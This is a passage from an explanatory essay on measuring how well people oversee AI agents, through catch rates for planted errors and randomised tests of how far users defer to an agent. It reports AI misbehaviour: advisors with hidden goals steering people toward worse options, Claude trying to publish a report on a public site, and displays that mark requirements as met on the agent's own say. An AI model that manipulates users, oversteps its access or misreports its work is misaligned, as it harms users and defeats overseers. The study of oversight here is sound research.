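The same gap affects the comparison between people and the automated check, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. If the testers had refused 13% of harmless prompts, refusing 13.6% of dangerous ones would mean they barely distinguished the two.

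Other features of the test could have raised or lowered the 13.6%. The testers may have been careless because the code was not theirs, or unusually careful because they knew about the evaluation. If the dangerous command's timing was not random, testers who saw it after 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw it early. Because each tester saw only one such command, the result could reflect a small group of careful people who would always refuse, or a large group who would each refuse about one time in seven. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to support making the automated check the default. Even so, a catch rate this low for clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence that approval by itself does not show that anyone reviewed the request.

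### Silent and visible faults in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how people review an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and faulty code for the other two. One fault was silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. The other was visible, because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get a passing result before moving on, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

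In one task, the agent had to work out how much each member of a club owed. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each one:

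| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

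Nearly all participants did some checking, so a log that recorded only whether they ran tests would have made them look careful. The paper therefore separates three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the work, measured by their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect.

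That last definition counts the four people who recognised a defect but could not repair it as failures. In a study of reliance, it makes sense to report recognition separately, since these people needed programming skill more than suspicion. Participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%). Skill also mattered in general, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

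The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. One participant said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap. Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the 72 tasks with correct code, so some of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion. But participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of tasks), and they recognised many more of the defects in the second. This suggests that they checked more effectively, possibly because of practice.

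The order of errors also affected the results. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that an obvious mistake makes people alert only briefly. The second group had just six participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to randomise the order of planted errors.

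### Confidence and time on task

Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had caught the defect. They rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their code met every requirement, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent defect remained. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Asking users beforehand how confident they are in general is no better as a substitute for testing them. In Li and colleagues' study, 75.3% of participants felt confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI, but they went on to miss most of the attacks.

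Time on task was more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Users need time to invent, run and interpret a relevant test, but they can feel confident as soon as the automatic checks pass. Some of the extra time was a result of catching the defect, though, because participants then had to repair it.

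Time is also useful only for comparing people on the same task. The billing task had the shortest average time (6.1 minutes) and the highest catch rate (75%). Participants spent longer on a task about overlapping class times (8.7 minutes), but only 1 of 12 fixed the defect. A fixed rule such as "less than eight minutes means over-reliance" would misjudge both tasks.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better than asking how confident they were. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. But the ratings did not reliably show which participants were more thorough than others, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

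Participants typed nothing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been doing useful work during these pauses, such as reading or thinking, which a keystroke count would have missed. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

### A display that saved time and raised confidence

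Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used errors that an agent had made itself. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks such as finding out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

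The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

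For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked it to the agent's steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the existing display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are derived from the averages in the paper.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
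| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, so the paper is right not to treat it as a meaningful improvement. Those two judgements raise the sensitivity score, *d*′, from 1.4 to 2.2 if we pool the answers and apply the usual correction for small numbers. With so few correct items, a study can produce a high *d*′ by chance.

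The change in confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, participants were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so low confidence gave some warning of a missed error. This difference disappeared with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that rows of green check marks may have contributed, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

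These effects are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved when catching errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence in missed errors barely excludes it. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which few people would do in everyday use, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors with either display.

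### Whether planted errors represent real ones

Half the answers in that third study were wrong, and the agent in *Looks Fine to Me* wrote faulty code for four of every six tasks. A good agent makes errors much less often, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

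According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, and much less because they become worse at seeing them. In studies the paper cites on road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned whether each answer was right. Researchers should therefore match both the error rate and the feedback that users would have in practice. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, comes closer to a realistic error rate than the studies of finished work.

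Planting errors also increases how often users encounter them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. Mixing 50 extra displays, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones raised the overall share to 25%, and people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so people had not simply become more willing to report a T.

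When participants had two kinds of target to find, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If something similar happens with agents, planting many wrong exchange rates will make users better at catching that error, but may not help them notice private spending in a business report. Their catch rate for planted errors would then overstate their catch rate for the agent's other mistakes. Airports face this problem when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to monitor security staff, as Becker and colleagues describe.

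Even at a realistic error rate, the measured catch rate depends on which errors the researcher plants. The catch rates for the six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* ranged from 8% to 75%. If nine-tenths of an agent's real errors were like the hardest defect to catch and the rest like the easiest, users would catch about 15% of them. With the proportions reversed, they would catch about 68%. To estimate *d*, the catch rate in the delegation rule, a researcher should find out which kinds of error the agent makes, measure the catch rate for each, and weight the results by how often each kind occurs.

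Errors from recorded incidents are probably more realistic than invented ones, because they come with a plausible reason. Anthropic describes how Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A user might approve that step because it looks like a sensible workaround. A command to delete everything, unrelated to the task, should be easier to recognise, which makes the testers' 13.6% catch rate for "clearly dangerous" commands more troubling.

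### Correct work that looks wrong

Ordinary correct work is a weak test of under-reliance, because even a suspicious user has little reason to reject it. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, and candidates must catch the errors and leave the correct content alone. In an expense report, the surprising item might be a genuine hotel bill of €900 for one night during a trade fair, or two payments to the same hotel that look like a duplicate but are a deposit and the balance.

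Suppose Karl reviews 100 lines and rejects three-quarters of those that look odd, without checking any of them. He accepts everything else.

| | Faulty lines rejected | Correct lines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that look odd | 12 of 16 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Lines that look normal | 0 of 4 | 0 of 72 |
| All lines | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

Among the lines that look odd, Karl rejects correct ones as often as faulty ones, so his *d*′ there is zero. His overall *d*′ is about 1.7, which makes him seem fairly discerning, but only because most odd-looking lines in this sample are wrong. A researcher can detect this by including enough odd-looking correct lines and normal-looking errors to calculate separate rates for each.

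The researcher should also distinguish rejecting an item from asking about it. Karl's doubt about the two hotel payments is reasonable, and asking a colleague whether they are duplicates takes a minute, whereas deleting one would lose the colleague money. Peh and colleagues count holding or refusing something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, but they treat raising it with the person responsible as the right response.

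This kind of test needs real participants. When Peh and colleagues told an AI to imitate candidates who check too much, it mostly behaved carefully instead. Anthropic's experiment could measure under-reliance by adding one more planted prompt per session, such as a command to delete files that turn out to be temporary ones the agent has just created. This would distinguish testers who read what they were approving, and so refused only the dangerous command, from those who refused both because they were suspicious of deletion in general.

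## Measuring deference when no answer is clearly correct

A researcher who plants errors needs to know which parts of the agent's work are wrong, but many choices in a workflow have several defensible answers. The employee's dinner with a client who is also an old friend could be a business or a private expense. If the agent calls it business and she leaves it that way, a researcher can't score her decision as a missed error or a correct approval. They can still measure deference, meaning how far users choose an option because the agent favours it.

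Such choices arise because users cannot specify everything in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, imagine a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the correct price on that assumption. The teacher checks it against the website, buys the tickets, and has to pay a surcharge at the door. The paper calls the price "task-valid", because it satisfies the request as written, but not "user-valid", because it does not suit this user. Only one price is right once the teacher mentions where the children live, whereas both answers about the client dinner may remain valid even after the employee has explained everything.

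Agents often make these choices without pointing them out. A researcher interviewed for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing long agent runs, called such choices "forks in the road" and a matter of taste. Another reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. That figure alone does not measure the agent's influence on him, since he might have picked most of those options anyway.

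### Standards that change during the task

Users may also change their minds about what counts as correct while the agent works. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Microsoft's web-browsing agent, they adjusted the success criteria to match. If a user changed the plan after seeing a final answer, the researchers scored both versions. One task was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. The researchers counted 5 of 10 attempts as successes, but a strict standard would have counted only the one that was fully correct. Three others did not include every recipe but were reasonable answers that the researchers had not anticipated.

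It makes sense to write down the user's standard before the agent starts, record each change to it, and score the result against both the original and final standards. But the employee may change her standard because she realises, on seeing the draft, that she cares about keeping private dinners out of it, or she may accept a looser standard because the agent has already used one. A researcher cannot tell which happened by comparing her standards before and after.

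### Randomising which option the agent favours

A researcher can measure the agent's influence by choosing two defensible options and randomly assigning which one the agent argues for. Suppose 200 employees each classify a dinner like this one. For a random half, the agent argues that it is a business expense, and for the rest, that it is private. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second call it business, the agent's argument changed the result by 50 percentage points. Random assignment should make the two groups' opinions otherwise similar on average, so the researcher doesn't need a correct answer or, unlike with the switch fraction, each person's own first answer.

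The share of people who go with the agent's lean is a different number. In this example, 80% of one group and 70% of the other did so, which averages 75%. An agent with no influence would still score 50%, even if nearly everyone preferred the same option. If 90% of people would call the dinner business regardless, they match the agent 90% of the time when it argues for business and 10% when it argues for private. With equal groups, the two measures are related as follows:

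Effect of the lean = 2 × (share who follow it) − 100%

Here that gives 2 × 75% − 100% = 50 points. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent recommends, the agent's lean determined the answers of half the employees. The other half would have given the same answer either way, and the coin matched that answer for half of them, which accounts for the remaining 25 points of the 75%.

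### A trial with 50 analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) used this method with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. Its board wanted to know whether to roll out or discontinue a voluntary advisory service it offered to members. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worthwhile, but the board had not defined productivity.

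The analysts had to make four decisions before their final recommendation, each with two defensible options. They did not know that the agent had been instructed to lean a randomly chosen way on all four decisions and on the recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, explains that the agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

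They followed its lean on 86% of the analytical decisions. By the formula above, this gives the paper's estimated effect of 72 percentage points. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points and the rate for each decision. The last column below applies the formula to those rates, so its values are approximate.

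| Decision | Options | Followed the agent's lean | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% | 84 |
| Weight of each farm | All equal, or by production | 90% | 80 |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82% | 64 |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 |

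The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. The paper estimates the effect at 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But each earlier choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A study that randomised only the agent's final advice would have missed most of this influence.

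In 38 cases, an analyst had expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. The 6% shows how often people change their minds without any disagreement from the agent, which a switch fraction leaves out. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, then gave way when the agent argued against two of the plan's choices. Asking users for their own plan first may reduce deference, but it evidently does not prevent it.

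However, KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the 72-point effect therefore came from the agent supplying a missing opinion rather than changing a settled one.

Several features of the trial limit how far the figure applies elsewhere. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent that presents both sides might have much less influence. The trial used only one task, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, but 50 people are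 too few to rule out moderate differences. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, though an effect this large is unlikely to result from the choice of analysis.

### What the analysts' explanations left out

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without being able to reread their conversation with the agent. In doing so, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every analytical lean were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once (71 versus 73 on a 0–100 scale).

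Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. That seems right, but the 15% does not mean that the other 85% hid the agent's role or were unaware of it. They had to say why they chose one option over another, and a statistical argument is a natural answer to that question, wherever they first heard it. Some repetition is also likely because there are only so many good reasons to measure yield per hectare, though the near-verbatim answers are harder to explain this way. A researcher could estimate how much repetition to expect by comparing these explanations with those of people who chose the same option without an agent.

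Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. A further experiment could show a random half of users the agent's recommendation with its reasons, and show the other half only the recommendation. If both groups followed it equally often, the reasons would not explain why users followed it.

### How far one extreme analysis moves people

A choice between two options is a coarse measure, because someone can be half convinced and still pick the same option. In the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured belief change on a continuous scale in 48 participants. They used a "multiverse" analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of analytical choices and look at the spread of results. Participants stated their belief about a question, saw an AI's analysis, and stated their belief again. In the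 baseline condition, they saw a single analysis that was defensible but gave an extreme result. The researchers measured belief change as weight of advice, the same fraction Bo and colleagues used for guesses about beans in a jar.

Suppose an analyst expects the farm service to raise productivity by 2%. She sees an analysis that puts the gain at 8% and changes her estimate to 5%, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If the median of all the defensible analyses is 3%, her estimate has moved from one percentage point below the median to two above it.

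When participants saw several analyses, they gave extreme results less weight, and their final answers were closer to the median. They rarely suggested specific alternatives to the agent's choices when asked what they would try next. Weight of advice fell when people could see that other choices led to different results, which supports using it as a measure of deference.

The paper describes giving heavy weight to an extreme result as over-reliance, but the measure doesn't support so strong a claim. The paper also acknowledges that a multiverse has no single best conclusion, so the median is a reference point and not the truth. Which results count as extreme depends on which analyses are judged defensible. A participant who sees only one analysis may have no way to know that it is unusual, so moving towards it could be sensible given what she knows, just as accepting wrong advice from a reliable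 system can be.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. They could show a random half of participants an analysis with a gain of 8% and the other half one with a gain of 0%. If the two groups' final estimates average 5.5% and 1.5%, the average weight of advice is (5.5 − 1.5) ÷ (8 − 0) = 0.5, provided people give both results the same weight. This avoids asking participants for an estimate before they see the analysis, which would affect their behaviour.

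### Influence and over-reliance

In the trial with 50 analysts, the agent's lean toward one option caused many of their choices. Because both options were defensible, this does not show that the analysts were wrong to defer. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the standard definition of over-reliance assumes a correct answer, which these decisions lacked.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial and emotional decisions. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. This effect was smaller than the 72 points in the farming trial, where no option was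 clearly worse, although the two measures are not directly comparable. But it moved people towards a worse choice, so researchers cannot judge how much harm an effect did from its size.

Even when no option is best for everyone, one may suit a particular user better. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants completed a questionnaire about their values before comparing three advisers' replies to eight dilemmas. A researcher could judge each person's choices against their own answers, checking whether people follow the agent less often when its random lean conflicts with their priorities. Suppose two groups each follow 75% of leans. One follows 95% of those that fit its members' priorities and 55% of those that conflict, while the other follows 75% of both. Only the first group's members take their own priorities into account. The questionnaire should come well before the task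 so that it doesn't prompt people to think about their values when they otherwise wouldn't.

### When many users defer to the same agent

There is a good case that deferring is often reasonable. If two options are equally good, choosing either has zero regret, and time spent deciding between them is wasted. For example, an employee loses nothing by accepting the agent's choice between two equally suitable expense categories. Deferring may also have been reasonable for the analysts, who were new to farming, heard an honest argument, and often had no view of their own to defend.

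They may also have had good reason to think the agent competent. Of the 50 analysts who used it, 3 made serious errors in method or code, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. Since the analysts chose whether to use the agent, it may not fully account for these differences.

This defence is weaker for the farming analysis than for the expense categories, because its options were equally defensible but led to different estimates and sometimes to opposite advice for the board. An analyst could reasonably accept the agent's choice and still report how the result would change under the other option. A study of deference should therefore record which option users picked and whether they examined or disclosed the alternatives.

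Even when deferring to an agent leaves no individual user worse off, it can lead many users to make the same choices. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. They warned that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, IT之家 reports.

Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. If the decisions were independent, two analysts would agree on any one of them 50% of the time and on all four about 6% of the time. Now suppose everyone used an agent that always favoured the same options and had the 72-point effect found in the trial, so that 86% chose the agent's option on each decision. Two analysts would then agree on one decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time. A board that commissioned two analyses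 might take their agreement as independent confirmation, when much of it came from the agent.

Uniform choices can be useful, as when a company wants all its employees to classify client dinners the same way. Uniformity becomes a problem when people count each choice as a separate judgement, as they do with repeated studies or second opinions. The trial could not show directly whether using the agent makes choices more uniform, because the coin flips gave analysts agents with different preferences. Measuring this would require letting the agent keep its usual preferences, randomly assigning people to work with or without it, and comparing how much choices vary within each group.
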